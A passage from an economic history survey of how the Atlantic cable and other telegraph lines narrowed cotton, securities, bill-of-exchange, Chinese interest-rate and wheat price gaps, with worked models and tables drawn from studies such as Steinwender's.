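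The information lag therefore fell overnight, as is visible in the daily series. It is less clear how quickly the price gap adjusted. In the plot of daily gaps reprinted in the American Economic Association's *Smaller world, better prices* (2018), the wide swings are gone after the line that marks the cable's opening. Steinwender does not estimate how many days the gap took to settle, and her averages for whole years would look much the same whether merchants adjusted in three days or in a month. August also provides limited evidence because deliveries of cotton to New York were smallest between June and August, and the new harvest began to arrive in September.

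She does show that, over the year as a whole, New York's price responded only to Liverpool prices at least ten days old before the cable. Afterwards it responded most to prices between one and five days old. Prices about two weeks old still had some influence, which she attributes to the longer market reports that steamers continued to carry.

The cotton trade probably put the cable to use so quickly because it needed few other changes to do so. Exchanges, common grades and newsrooms already existed, and many merchant houses had a relative or agent in the other city. Land telegraphs already carried prices to and from the ports. Merchants already acted on the latest Liverpool price, and the cable let them get it sooner.

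### Why she thinks the cable did it

Comparing two years can mislead because other things also change between them. The cable's timing reduces this problem somewhat. Few people had expected the 1866 expedition to succeed, and the Great Eastern's speed in laying the line depended on the weather, so merchants could not have held back cotton in July in expectation of a cable on the 28th.

Steinwender also looked for smaller changes in the age of the news that had nothing to do with cotton. Before the cable, the weather slowed some steamers and sped up others. After the cable opened, technical faults sometimes cut the connection. If old news drove the two prices apart, the gap between them should have varied more on days when the news was older. Across the two years together, each extra day of lag went with a variance in the gap about 23 per cent higher.

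Most of the variation in lag, however, is between the two years, so this figure largely repeats the comparison it is meant to check. When she used only the variation within each year, a stricter test, the estimate fell to about 15 per cent a day with a standard error of 9. (The standard error measures how far an estimate might be off by chance, and researchers usually want the estimate to be at least twice as large.) The effect is in the expected direction, but if the lag had no effect, chance would produce an estimate this far from zero about one time in ten. If 15 per cent is right, cutting the lag by 8.7 days would have lowered the variance by about 73 per cent, compared with the actual fall of 88 per cent on the same measure. The estimate based on delays from weather and breakdowns can thus account for most of the change, though with a wide margin of error.

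Comparing the news merchants had with the news they didn't yet have gives much firmer results. In the year before the cable, when the latest Liverpool price to reach New York by steamer was 10 per cent higher, New York's price was about 4 per cent higher. The previous day's Liverpool price, which nobody in New York could know, had no detectable effect (an estimate of 0.002, with a standard error of 0.066). In the year after the cable, New York's price was about 7 per cent higher when the previous day's Liverpool price was 10 per cent higher, and the ten-day-old price that a steamer would have brought hardly mattered. A general trend, such as recovery from the war, is unlikely to have produced this pattern.

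Merchants reacted more strongly to the fresher price, probably because it was a better guide to what they would get when the cargo landed. They do not seem to have relied fully on even the freshest price. The gap between New York's price and the last known Liverpool price shrank after the cable. It would have stayed the same if merchants had shipped cotton until New York's price matched the last known Liverpool price, less costs, so they must have been giving less weight to older prices. Steinwender thinks they also demanded less compensation for risk once their news was fresher. Fiercer competition would also have narrowed the gap by reducing profit margins, but she found no change in how concentrated the trade was.

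Liverpool's price hardly responded to news from New York, either before or after the cable. A Liverpool importer acting on New York news had to send an order back, which before the cable would be out of date when it arrived. It made more sense to keep an agent in New York with instructions for what to do in each case.

### Freight, the Civil War and the weeks without trade

In her remaining checks, Steinwender looked at what besides the cable might have narrowed the price gap. Lower freight rates are the obvious candidate, and rates did fall, from 0.28 to 0.24 pence a pound by sailing ship and from 0.51 to 0.39 by steamer. Those declines are far too small to explain the 0.91 pence drop in the gap. When she subtracted all transport costs, including insurance, dock charges and brokerage, the remaining gap still fell from 1.52 to 0.81 pence.

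In May 1866 the threat of war between Austria and Prussia frightened buyers so badly that the Liverpool price dropped below New York's and exports stopped for about four weeks. During such a period the law of one price only weakly constrains prices, because the gap can be anywhere between the costs of shipping in one direction and in the other without giving merchants a reason to act. All four weeks fell before the cable, so they make the first year look more volatile than it was for people who were trading. Leaving them out removes about a third of the fall in variance, but the variance still falls by about 90 per cent, from roughly 2.2 to 0.2.

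Steinwender's data begin three months after the end of the Civil War, which had cut cotton production from four million bales a year to one million. The first harvest after the war brought in about two million bales, and production did not recover fully until 1870. A disorderly first year of recovery could have caused some of the swings. But when Steinwender controlled for the cotton arriving in New York each day, the fall in the gap was almost unchanged, and she pointed out that the two harvests in her data were of similar size.

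The war is a bigger problem for the export figures. The raw increase of 172 bales a day has a standard error of 72, so pure chance is an unlikely explanation. Without the no-trade weeks, the increase shrinks to about 130 bales on a base of 510, with a standard error of about 80. It grows to 470 bales once she holds transport costs constant, but she concedes that transport costs may depend on exports, since merchants who want to ship more cotton will bid up freight. When she also allowed for differences between harvest years in the 2014 version, the increase fell from 470 bales to 270. The new cotton year began in September 1866, about five weeks after the cable opened, so she can barely separate the effect of the cable from that of a new harvest with her data.

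She did find that total American exports and those from New Orleans rose too, so merchants had not just redirected cotton through New York. In the year before the cable, exports clearly responded to news. When the latest known Liverpool price was 1 per cent higher, New York merchants shipped about 2.4 per cent more, and prices they had not yet heard about had no effect. The corresponding estimate for after the cable is too imprecise to be useful. I therefore expect that faster news changed how much cotton merchants shipped, but 37 per cent is a rough estimate of the change.

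### How much of the gap closed

The 35 per cent fall in the price gap is smaller when measured against the price of cotton, which also became much cheaper between the two years. The gap was about 16 per cent of New York's price before the cable and about 14 per cent after it, a fall of only about an eighth.

Whether to measure the gap in pence or as a percentage of the cotton price depends on how shippers charged. If moving a pound of cotton costs a penny whether the cotton is worth 15 pence or 11, a fall in its price should not shrink the gap, so any narrowing in pence is a real improvement. If shipping costs are a percentage of the price, the gap should shrink along with the price, and only a fall in the percentage is an improvement. Steinwender works in pence ("in levels") because, by her figures from merchants' account books, 83 per cent of transport costs depended on weight.

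That share seems too high for these years. In the 2014 version she set the charges that depended on value, such as insurance and brokerage, at 3.1 per cent of New York's price. With cotton at 15.55 pence, these charges came to 0.48 pence out of total transport costs of about 1.04 pence, so nearly half of the cost moved with the price of cotton in the year before the cable. It is better to subtract the actual transport costs and compare the remaining gap with the price. That gap fell from about 10 per cent of New York's price to about 7. Her own check with logarithms, which compares prices in proportional terms, also shows a fall, of about two percentage points.

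The average gap narrowed on all of these measures, by between an eighth and nearly a half. The swings around that average depend less on which measure is used. On a typical day, the gap differed from its average by about 12 per cent of New York's price before the cable and about 4 per cent after it.

But the gap may have been steadier in the second year partly because the market was calmer. The standard errors in her summary table imply that Liverpool's price itself varied only about half as much that year as in the first, which included the approach of war in Europe. The cable may have caused some of this calm, because cotton that arrives when the mills need it keeps the price from spiking. Only the tests within each year can separate the two explanations, and the one that bears directly on the size of the swings is the imprecise one about weather and breakdowns.

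### A model of merchants who have to guess

Steinwender built a model to explain why better news should narrow the price gap and make exports larger and more variable. In the model, merchants buy cotton in New York, where the price rises as they buy more, and sell it in Liverpool, where the price falls as more arrives. Shipping takes one period (about ten days) and costs a fixed amount per pound. Demand in Liverpool varies randomly, but a strong week tends to be followed by another fairly strong one, so recent news helps merchants predict demand.

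There are many competing merchants, and none can influence the price. They keep buying until the price they expect in Liverpool equals New York's price plus the cost of shipping. If the expected price is too low even for the first bale, they ship nothing. Leaving aside storage, this gives

exports = (expected demand − New York's base price − shipping cost) / (supply slope + demand slope), or zero if that is negative.

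Here "expected demand" is the Liverpool price merchants would expect if no cotton arrived. They based this expectation on news one period old before the cable and on current news afterwards. The base price is New York's price if nobody exported, and the slopes are how much each price changes with each additional thousand bales.

Suppose New York's base price is 10 pence, shipping costs 1 penny, and each thousand bales shipped raises the New York price by half a penny and lowers the Liverpool price by half a penny. Merchants normally expect a base price of 13 pence in Liverpool, so they ship 2,000 bales. Cotton then sells for 11 pence in New York and 12 in Liverpool, a gap equal to the cost of shipping. Now suppose Liverpool demand is either strong, with a base price of 16 pence, or weak, with a base price of 10, and stays that way until the cargo lands.

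| | Exports (bales) | New York price | Liverpool price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong demand, merchants don't know | 2,000 | 11 | 15 | 4 |
| Strong demand, merchants know | 5,000 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 1 |
| Weak demand, merchants don't know | 2,000 | 11 | 9 | −2 |
| Weak demand, merchants know | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If strong and weak periods are equally common, knowing about them raises average exports from 2,000 to 2,500 bales and makes exports swing between 0 and 5,000. The average gap falls from 1 penny to half a penny, and its swings shrink from 3 pence either side of the average to half a penny. These are the same four changes Steinwender found in the newspapers.

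Average exports rise because merchants cannot ship a negative amount. The formula gives exports of 5,000 bales in the strong period and minus 1,000 in the weak one, which average 2,000, the same as before. But merchants do not ship cotton back from Liverpool when the forecast is bad, so exports in the weak period are zero and the average rises to 2,500.

The example exaggerates by assuming that merchants know exactly what demand will be on arrival. Even with the cable, they had to forecast demand about ten days ahead. Newer prices helped them little when changes in demand vanished overnight, because yesterday's price was then no better a guide than last week's, or when changes lasted for months, because last week's price was then nearly as good as yesterday's. In Steinwender's model, the variability of exports responds most to fresh news when about 70 per cent of a change in demand carries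 over from one ten-day period to the next.

Cotton can be stored, but warehouses did not make the cable unnecessary. Traders near the port held about 80 per cent of the stock and could sell when the price rose. But they would not sell everything in the first week of high prices, since demand might be even higher the next week, and they could not sell more than they had. The mills kept little raw cotton because it was bulky, tied up money and burned easily. They kept buying when the price was high because they wanted to run their expensive machinery without a break.

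Steinwender advises using the model for the direction of the effects, not their size. With storage costs set to match the stocks that traders held, the model predicts a 54 per cent fall in the average price gap after transport costs, close to the 49 per cent in the data. But it predicts a fall of only 39 per cent in the variance, compared with 95 per cent in the data, and a rise of less than 4 per cent in exports, compared with 38 per cent. Steinwender suggests that merchants disliked risk and shipped less when they were uncertain. Adding a risk premium brings the predicted rise in exports to 36 per cent, but makes the predicted average gap negative.

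### How a price gap becomes a gain of 8 per cent

Her welfare estimate does not depend on those simulations. It needs only the observed price gaps and the two slopes. In the example with strong demand and no news, merchants shipped 3,000 bales too few. The first of the missing bales would have been worth 3 pence a pound more in Liverpool than it cost to buy and ship, and the last would have been worth nothing extra, so the average loss was 1.5 pence a pound. A bale weighed about 400 pounds, which puts the deadweight loss at 1.8 million pence, or £7,500. The general formula for a shipment is

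loss = (price gap after transport costs)² / (2 × (supply slope + demand slope)),

where the gap compares the Liverpool price on arrival with the New York price on departure. In her full model with storage this is a lower limit on the loss. Because the gap is squared, one error of 4 pence costs as much as sixteen errors of 1 penny, and an error in either direction counts as a loss. This is why the variance matters so much more than the average.

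The slopes of supply and demand are hard to estimate because when both the price and the quantity of a good change, an economist can't easily tell whether sellers or buyers caused it. To estimate demand in Liverpool, Steinwender used the time cotton spent at sea. The cotton that arrived on a given day had left New York earlier, so its quantity could not be a response to that day's surprises in demand. To estimate supply in New York, she used news from Liverpool, which changed how much merchants wanted to buy but not how much cotton farmers had grown. She estimated that an extra thousand bales in a day lowered Liverpool's price by about 0.05 pence and raised New York's by about 1.8 pence.

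With these slopes, the yearly loss compared with perfect foresight was about £838,000 before the cable and £109,000 after it. The difference of £728,000 is about 8 per cent of the value of the cotton exported. About three-quarters of this gain came from the smaller variance of the price gap, as cotton reached Liverpool in the weeks when the mills wanted it, and the rest came from the smaller average gap. Steinwender, in *How information frictions affect trade and price patterns*, traces the gain to surges in Liverpool's demand that imports had been too slow to meet before the cable. The largest surge was in September 1865, and without it the estimate falls to 7 per cent.

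The result depends heavily on the supply slope. A simple regression puts the slope at 0.07 pence, and with that figure the formula would give a gain larger than the value of the whole trade. Steinwender attributes the low figure to rough data, because newspapers reported New York's stocks only weekly or less often and she had to spread the changes evenly over the days. Her corrected estimates stay close to 1.8 across several methods, though they range from 1.6 in the first year to 2.5 in the second. Her confidence interval for the gain, 4 to 13 per cent, reflects only uncertainty about the slopes. It doesn't allow for the possibility that a quieter year in Europe caused part of the calmer gap, which would make the gain from the cable smaller.

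The weak evidence on average exports matters less, because the formula does not use the increase in exports. The dispute over whether to measure in pence or percentages mainly affects the quarter of the gain that came from the average price gap.

The model assumes that competing merchants break even on average, so it can't show whether they profited from the cable. It assigns the gain to the people who sold cotton in New York and those who bought it in Liverpool. Steinwender told Fessenden that, as a very rough estimate, the United States got perhaps 75 per cent of the gain, but that she could not tell from her data how farmers, middlemen and speculators divided it.

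### What two years leave out

Steinwender could not easily have started her data earlier, because the wartime blockade had cut off American cotton exports and newspapers did not print daily cotton prices before the war. Her first year is therefore the first year of peace, when the harvest was half its normal size and prices were very high, and she has no ordinary year to compare it with. She could have continued past July 1867, but she kept the periods before and after the cable equal in length. Her results therefore don't show whether the price gap stayed narrow or whether merchants found new uses for the cable in later years.

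Her model predicts that traders with fresher news should need smaller stocks, but in the first year stocks rose by about half. Leaving out the Civil War, Liverpool's stocks were roughly half as large, in relative terms, over the five years after the cable as in the years before it. Traders apparently took a while to realise how much less cotton they needed to keep, and the 8 per cent includes none of the storage costs they eventually saved. Transatlantic trading in cotton futures began in 1868 at the earliest, too late to appear in her data.

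The telegraph also affected manufacturing, but more slowly. Juhász and Steinwender found in *Spinning the Web* (2018) that it mainly increased trade in goods such as yarn and plain cloth, which buyers could order from a description without seeing a sample. The telegraph also helped technology spread between countries, because firms abroad imported machinery and learned about production from the half-finished goods they bought.

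## Securities prices in New York and London

Securities prices should have responded to the cable even faster than cotton prices did, because traders can close a price gap between two securities markets without shipping anything first.

Suppose a US government bond sells for $700 in New York and the equivalent of $710 in London. Before the cable, a New York broker learned of the $710 price ten days late. If he then bought a bond and shipped it to London, his profit depended on the price there when it arrived, 20 days after the $710 quote. Once the cable opened, he could buy a bond in New York and telegraph a partner in London to sell one the partner already held. Both trades took place within about a day, and the New York bond could follow by steamer to replace the one sold. Brokers on the London Stock Exchange later built a large business on such trades.

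A cotton merchant gained less than a broker from the same telegram, because his cotton still had to cross the ocean. With the cable, the merchant had to forecast about 11 days ahead instead of about 20, while the broker had to forecast about one day ahead instead of 20.

How much that matters depends on how far prices move in the meantime. If a price follows what economists call a random walk, changing by a typical amount *s* each day in a direction nobody can predict, its typical change over *n* days is *s* × √*n*. Say the bond's London price typically moves $3 a day, and traders in New York copy the latest London price they have. With ten-day-old news, the New York price will typically be off by about $9.50. With day-old news it will be off by $3, which is 68 per cent less. The New York price is too high as often as it is too low, so the average gap is zero in both cases. A calmer market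 would also shrink the errors. If the typical daily movement halved to $1.50, the New York price would typically be off by about $4.75 with ten-day-old news.

### A government bond and a railway share

Garbade and Silber (1978), in *Technology, communication and the performance of financial markets, 1840-1975*, studied US government bonds that traded in both New York and London. The bonds had the same terms in both cities, so Garbade and Silber did not have to match grades as Steinwender did for cotton. They found that the bonds' returns in the two cities converged after the cable opened.

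Hoag (2006), in *The Atlantic Telegraph Cable and Capital Market Information Flows*, used an event study to compare daily prices of a single railway security in New York and London before and after the cable opened in July 1866. If price falls on one exchange repeatedly appear on the other ten days later, news is taking ten days to cross. Hoag found some evidence that this lag fell from ten days to zero.

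A cointegration test also supported this result. Two prices are cointegrated if each can drift without limit but the gap between them keeps returning to a stable average, as it should when arbitrage pulls the prices together.

Hoag also found that he could estimate the steamships' crossing times by comparing the security's prices on the two exchanges. This is possible only if traders acted as soon as a ship brought the news. If they had taken three days to decide, the prices would have implied a voyage of 13 days instead of 10. The markets were therefore already making good use of the news they had, and the delay came from the voyage.

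The lag of zero and the 1.31 days that Steinwender found in the newspapers measure different things. Daily prices can only show a lag in whole days. London is five hours ahead of New York, so a price from the London morning could affect New York trading on the same date if the line was clear. Brokers who paid for their own telegrams may also have received prices before the newspapers from which Steinwender took her dates.

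Hoag warned that the convergence might have had other causes, and Herger (2024) repeats the warning in *Currency speculation around the opening of the telegraph between London and Paris*. The American Civil War had ended in 1865. Overend Gurney, a leading London discount house (a firm that bought merchants' bills before they fell due), collapsed in May 1866, and the panic that followed was easing by the time the cable opened. People in a panic sell whatever they can to raise cash, which could push London's price well below New York's for days before anyone across the ocean heard about it. Once the panic passed, the gaps would have narrowed even without a cable.

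The same doubt applies to Garbade and Silber's bonds, perhaps more strongly, because their value depended on the finances of a government that had just fought the war. But a calmer market can't explain a shorter lag. In the $700 bond example, halving the daily movement halved the gap but left the news ten days old. New York traders could not react to a London price before the ship carrying it arrived, however calm the market was. Hoag's finding about the lag is therefore better evidence of the cable's effect than the convergence of prices is, though it comes from one security.

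### Prices that agreed before the telegraph

American securities had traded in London for decades before the Atlantic cable. In 1803 foreigners owned about $59 million of the $122 million of American securities outstanding, according to Sylla, Wilson and Wright (2002), in *Trans-Atlantic Capital Market Integration, 1790-1845*. They collected prices for a 3 per cent government bond and for shares in the First and Second Banks of the United States, the country's early central banks. They found little sign of market integration before 1816, but from then on the same securities sold for virtually the same prices in London and the United States, even though news took about a month to cross the Atlantic.

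Sylla and colleagues suggest that scheduled packet ships made the difference by bringing news more often and at more regular intervals. By then the London market was also well organised. A directory for 1816 and 1817 listed three London brokers who specialised in American securities, and Barings, a London bank, had long paid investors in Europe the interest on American debt. Brokers could start using the cable so quickly half a century later because they already had customers and partners abroad.

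London's prices also followed New York's more than New York's followed London's. Steinwender found the reverse for cotton, where New York's prices responded to Liverpool's. In both cases the market further from the news followed the nearer one, because news about an American bank came mostly from America and news about the mills' demand for cotton came from Lancashire.

London quotations were patchy, so Sylla and colleagues compared month-end prices. These can show that prices in the two cities stayed close over the years, but they show much less about what happened between one ship and the next. A government bond pays a fixed sum and its value usually changes slowly, so a month-old price is also a better guide to its value than to the value of cotton in a year when mills were short of it.

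Securities prices also move without news. In the eighteenth century, Amsterdam traded English shares on news that came by sailing boat, and bad weather often delayed the boats. *The boats that did not sail* (2013) uses these delays to separate the effect of news from everything else. Amsterdam prices reacted strongly when a boat arrived, but they also moved a good deal when none did. Some of that movement came from traders with private information, and some from people who just needed to buy or sell, which temporarily pushed prices away from their usual level. A telegraph can reduce these temporary shifts too, because a London trader who hears that shares are cheap in Amsterdam can buy there the same day.

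Herger tested how well traders had managed without a telegraph by studying the first international submarine line, from London to Paris. A cable laid in 1850 had failed within hours. The cable laid in September 1851 was more than a kilometre too short, and engineers had to extend it before the line opened on 13 November. *The Economist* reported that the first message from London gave the Stock Exchange's prices up to noon. The line cut the lag by much less than the Atlantic cable did, since a letter between London and Paris took only about a day.

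He looked at bills of exchange, which were written orders to pay a sum on a certain date that the holder could sell before then. A London trader with £10,000 to spare for three months could lend it at home by buying a merchant's bill, or he could send it through Paris. Suppose he bought francs in London at 25.25 to the pound, and his partner in Paris spent them, at 25.05 to the pound, on a bill payable in pounds in London three months later. Each pound would come back as 25.25 / 25.05, or about 1.008 pounds. That is a return of 0.8 per cent in three months, or about 3.2 per cent a year, and he would choose Paris if lending in London returned less. Banks made such trades long before the telegraph. In 1832 James Rothschild in Paris complained to his brother Nathan in London that the bills Nathan was sending him lost money at the rates in Paris.

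The trader could see the first of those exchange rates in London, but before the telegraph he had to guess the second, because the newest Paris rate he knew was at least a day old. If his guesses were poor, the return through Paris should have followed London's interest rate only loosely until November 1851, and closely afterwards.

Herger used prices from 182 Fridays between January 1850 and July 1853. When London's rate was one percentage point higher, the Paris return was 0.69 points higher before the line opened and 0.93 points higher afterwards. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from one for one. Herger tested whether the whole relationship had changed and concluded that it had not. That conclusion is a little too firm, because if the telegraph had made no difference, the test would give a result at least this large about 10% of the time. A version that uses changes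 in the Bank of England's official rate to isolate changes in the market rate gives 0.78 points before the line opened and 1.00 afterwards, and the probability falls to about 6%.

Any change was small in money terms. Herger's estimates imply the following yearly returns through Paris:

| London rate | Paris return before the telegraph | Paris return after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.36% | 2.14% |
| 2.5% | 3.05% | 3.07% |
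| 3.25% | 3.56% | 3.76% |

The two lines are never much more than a fifth of a percentage point apart. On £10,000 for three months, that difference comes to about £5, roughly the price of five telegrams from Paris in 1851, at 19 shillings each.

Herger also tested whether traders' guesses about the Paris rate had been too high or too low on average. The estimated bias was 0.02 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12, and it stayed small and statistically insignificant when he used a different interest rate or different years. The estimate assumes that the risk of holding francs was the same before and after the line opened. That is doubtful, because Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in Paris on 2 December 1851, less than three weeks after the opening.

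A lack of bias also allows large errors in both directions. If the Paris rate moved from 25.05 to 25.07 overnight, the trader in the example would make about £72 instead of £80. If it moved the other way the following week, he would make £8 more than he expected, and the two surprises would cancel out in Herger's average. The telegraph may have reduced such surprises, since London's rate accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in the Paris return before the line opened and 65 per cent afterwards, but larger swings in London's rate could have produced the same change.

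### Telegraph lines in imperial China

Large banks in both London and Paris had offices or relatives in the other city. *Telegraph and capital market integration* (2026) studies late imperial China, where the telegraph reached prefectures (administrative districts) one after another. It measures the gap in interest rates between each pair of prefectures and how that gap changed once a telegraph connected them.

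The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among pairs without a connection from the change among pairs that got one, so that a general trend towards more similar interest rates does not count as an effect of the telegraph. For example, if the gap fell by 1.77 percentage points in connected pairs and by 0.5 points in the others (both figures are invented), the estimated effect would be 1.27 points, the effect the study found. The method works only if the connected pairs would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest, and the study assumes that the timing of construction had little to do with local lending.

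The telegraph's effect was larger where institutions were better and transport was easier. That makes sense, because a lender gains little from knowing that borrowers in another prefecture will pay higher interest if he can't get his money there or make them repay it.

Banks also strengthened the effect, but for the *piaohao*, the traditional Chinese banks, this was clear only when the same firm operated at both ends. The study takes this to mean that these banks passed information along their own networks and did not share it with others. In the cotton trade, by contrast, every merchant could read the foreign prices for free. The gain from a telegraph line between two prefectures could therefore depend on which banks had branches in each.

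The results from China and from London and Paris are consistent but not directly comparable, since the Chinese study measures differences in interest rates between districts and the London and Paris study measures how closely the returns on two ways of investing money tracked each other. Bankers in London and Paris had spent decades trading on day-old letters, so there was little average gap left for the telegraph to remove. In China, where rates still differed between districts, it removed more, provided that lenders could act on what they learned.

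### Whether faster prices are better prices

All these studies test whether prices in two places agree, but prices can agree and both be wrong. Bliss, Warachka and Weidenmier (2025), in *How the Stock Ticker Decreased Price Efficiency in the Early 20th Century*, argue that faster news from the stock ticker, a telegraph that printed share prices on a strip of paper, made prices less accurate. The ticker first appeared in November 1867, sixteen months after the Atlantic cable, but their evidence is from 1927 to 1981.

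Bliss and colleagues counted the New York Stock Exchange ticker's subscribers in each state each year and looked at the shares of companies based there. If a share's price already reflects everything people know, today's rise should not help anyone predict tomorrow's. They found that when a state gained ticker subscriptions, a rise in its companies' shares became more likely to be followed by another, and the shares also moved more closely together. They think small investors crowded into brokers' offices to watch the tape and bought whatever was going up.

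The autocorrelation of returns measures this. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when today's return doesn't help predict tomorrow's. It rose by 0.006 in years when a state's subscriptions grew and fell by about 0.007 in the others. The difference is tiny, though probably not due to chance. Trading increased with the number of tickers, but the gap between buying and selling prices, one of the costs of trading, did not change.

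Brokers may have ordered more tickers where investors were already excited, so Bliss and colleagues used the federally regulated cost of sending data from New York to each state to test whether the tickers themselves had an effect. Lower costs led to more subscriptions, and shares in those states then followed their own trends more strongly. When they reshuffled the subscription figures at random, the effect disappeared. These results make it more plausible that the tickers caused the trend chasing.

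Their argument is a weaker objection to the cable than it might seem. An investor reading the ticker learned that a share had gone up, but had to guess whether it had gone up too far. A broker who learned by cable that the same bond was selling for $700 in one city and $710 in the other knew where to buy and where to sell. Trend chasers may have used the cable as well, but they would have affected the level of both prices more than the gap between them. The studies by Hoag and by Garbade and Silber measure whether prices in the two cities matched, so they can't show whether those prices were good estimates of the securities' value.

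Field (1998), in *The Telegraphic Transmission of Financial Asset Prices and Orders to Trade*, doubts that faster securities trading did much for the economy as a whole. The telegraph made each trade cheaper, but people traded so much more that exchanges, brokers and short-term traders used more resources in total. Field thinks society probably got a much lower return on these resources than on the telegraph's other main business use, the control of logistics, such as railway traffic between stations.

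The difference between bonds and cotton helps explain why. When a bond sells in New York for $10 less than it is worth in London, the buyer gains the $10 that the seller loses, but when old news keeps cotton from the mills that need it, there is a deadweight loss. Mispriced securities can also waste resources, by sending new capital to the wrong borrower or by making investors demand a higher return for the risk. But much of what an arbitrageur earned by being nine days ahead was somebody else's loss.

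In the random-walk example, the cable cuts the typical error in New York's price by about two-thirds. It doesn't change the average gap between New York and London prices, which was already zero because traders forecast without bias. A broker would have paid well for the smaller error, since he could lose money on any single trade. To everyone else it was probably worth much less than the 8 per cent of export value that Steinwender estimated for cotton, even though securities traders could act on the news sooner than cotton traders.

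## Grain prices and the gains that took decades

Cotton merchants could act on the cable within weeks, and securities brokers were probably quicker. Wheat merchants had to wait much longer, and telegraphy was only part of the reason.

### How quickly a gap in wheat prices closed

Before the telegraph, sending a message from Chicago to Liverpool and getting an answer took three to four weeks. Ejrnæs and Persson (2006), in *The Gains from Improved Market Efficiency*, studied how long wheat prices in the two cities took to recover from a disturbance. They collected weekly prices and transport costs for about 1858 to 1862, when the trade was lively, and for 1883 to 1889, when it had settled at a high level.

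They did not expect the law of one price to hold exactly on any given day, only that arbitrage would restore it over several weeks after a war scare or a bad harvest. Economists describe this with an error-correction model, in which part of last week's error disappears this week:

change in Liverpool price = a × (last week's gap − usual gap) + new disturbance

change in Chicago price = b × (last week's gap − usual gap) + new disturbance

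Prices are in logarithms, so changes and gaps are roughly percentages. The gap is the difference between the Liverpool price and the Chicago price plus transport, and the usual gap covers costs that Ejrnæs and Persson could not observe, such as insurance and commissions. *a* should be negative, because the Liverpool price falls when wheat is too expensive there, and *b* should be positive, because exporters then bid up the Chicago price.

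If Liverpool wheat was 10 per cent too expensive in the earlier period, the Liverpool price fell by about 0.4 per cent over the next week and the Chicago price rose by about 1.2 per cent. The error therefore shrank by roughly 15 per cent each week, and half of it disappeared in 4.2 weeks. In the later period the error shrank by about a third each week.

| | 1858–62 | 1883–89 |
|---|---|---|
| Liverpool's weekly response (*a*) | −0.038 | −0.219 |
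| Chicago's weekly response (*b*) | 0.115 | 0.123 |
| Half-life of an error (weeks) | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Average size of an error | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| Typical weekly disturbance in Chicago | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Typical weekly disturbance in Liverpool | 2.1% | 3.0% |

Nearly all the extra speed came from Liverpool, where prices had hardly reacted to an error in the earlier period. Chicago's response barely changed, but the disturbances there became much smaller.

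The 4.2-week estimate is imprecise because it depends on a single extreme price from 13 May 1861, a month after the Civil War began. Without that week, the half-life rises to 6.9 weeks, or 8.9 if the wheat travelled to New York by lake and canal instead of by rail. Either figure would make the improvement larger.

The earlier prices were also for different grades of wheat. The Chicago price was for Spring No. 2, and the Liverpool price was for American white, which was better. That is why the Liverpool price was usually about 32 per cent above the Chicago price plus transport. By the 1880s the grades nearly matched and the usual gap was close to zero. The prices of two grades can diverge for reasons unrelated to news, so the mismatch may explain some of the slow adjustment before the cable.

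Ejrnæs and Persson had avoided this problem in an earlier version, *The nature and costs of dis-equilibrium trade* (2005), which used New York prices and a matching grade. In that version, the half-life between New York and Liverpool fell only from 3.5 weeks in 1855–62 to 3.0 in 1877–83. Between New York and London it was 3.0 weeks in 1878–85 and 2.6 in 1886–95. They considered the Chicago data an improvement, but New York and Liverpool were the two ends of the ocean crossing, the part of the route that the cable served. If the cable had been the main cause, the half-life there should have fallen by more than half a week.

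### What the slow adjustment cost

To estimate how much trade was lost to price errors, Ejrnæs and Persson assumed that buyers buy less when wheat in Liverpool is too expensive and sellers sell less when it is too cheap. How much less depends on the elasticity, the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1 per cent change in price. With an elasticity of 1 for British demand and 1.5 for American supply, the errors reduced trade by 14.8 per cent in the earlier period and 5.4 per cent in the later one, a gain of 9.4 percentage points. With both elasticities at 0.5, the losses were 5.7 and 2.1 per cent, a gain of 3.6 points.

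The published version, *The gains from improved market efficiency* (2010), concluded that deadweight losses had fallen significantly and challenged the common view among economists that such losses are almost always too small to matter. Chilosi and Federico (2019), in *The effects of market integration during the first globalization*, summarise the published result as a 2 per cent rise in wheat exports, well below the range in the working paper. They also describe the cotton result as an 8 per cent rise in exports, but 8 per cent is Steinwender's estimate of the welfare gain as a share of export value, so their 2 per cent may be a welfare gain too. Either way, the wheat estimate is about a quarter of the cotton estimate.

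Ejrnæs and Persson also argue that better information probably did more for trade than cheaper ocean freight. Freight across the Atlantic fell from about 10.5 per cent of the price of wheat in 1850 to 7 per cent in 1900. If producers and consumers split the saving, producers would have received prices about 1.75 per cent higher, and with a supply elasticity of 1 they would have increased exports by the same percentage. That is about half the lowest estimate in the 2006 version, but close to the 2 per cent that Chilosi and Federico report.

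The comparison also leaves out the journey from Chicago to the coast, and cheaper transport makes the information gain look larger. Dealers pay the same freight whatever wheat sells for, so any shortfall in the Liverpool price comes out of what they can offer in Chicago. If freight takes half of the Liverpool price, wheat that sells 8 per cent too cheaply in Liverpool is worth 16 per cent less in Chicago. The published averages imply that a Liverpool shortfall of 7.6 per cent meant one of about 15 per cent for Chicago sellers in the earlier period, while a shortfall of 3.9 per cent in the 1880s meant one of only about 5 per cent. If transport had already been that cheap in 1858, and the errors in Liverpool just as large, the same formula would put the early loss at about 11 per cent of trade instead of 14.8, and the gain at about 5.6 percentage points instead of 9.4. Cheaper transport would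 then account for roughly two-fifths of the upper estimate.

### The missing years

Steinwender raises the most serious objection to the wheat evidence, that the price series has a gap of about 15 years around 1866. The Chicago data in the 2006 version have an even longer gap, from 1862 to 1883. Other things besides the cable also changed in that time.

Economists disagree about which changes mattered most for wheat. Chilosi and Federico attribute most of the narrowing of the gap between American and British prices to lower freight rates, and a sizeable part to Britain's opening to imports in 1846. Federico and Persson consider trade policy the most important factor over the longer period covered in *Market Integration and Convergence in the World Wheat Market, 1800-2000*.

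Those explanations account for the average gap better than for the half-life. A lower freight rate reduces the gap that merchants regard as normal, but it does not obviously make them correct departures from that gap faster. The growth of the commercial press is a stronger alternative explanation, and Ejrnæs and Persson do not try to separate its effect from the telegraph's. They date the great change to the mid-1870s, when newspapers and trade papers began to print cabled prices daily and people in Britain could read the previous day's prices from New York and Chicago. Large firms could already buy their own telegrams, but smaller traders had to wait for the press.

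American wheat exports were also close to nil in 1866. The change that Ejrnæs and Persson describe came about nine years after the cable, but for part of that time there was hardly any trade for faster news to improve. The time merchants needed to learn to use the telegraph can therefore explain only part of the delay.

### Selling cotton before it landed

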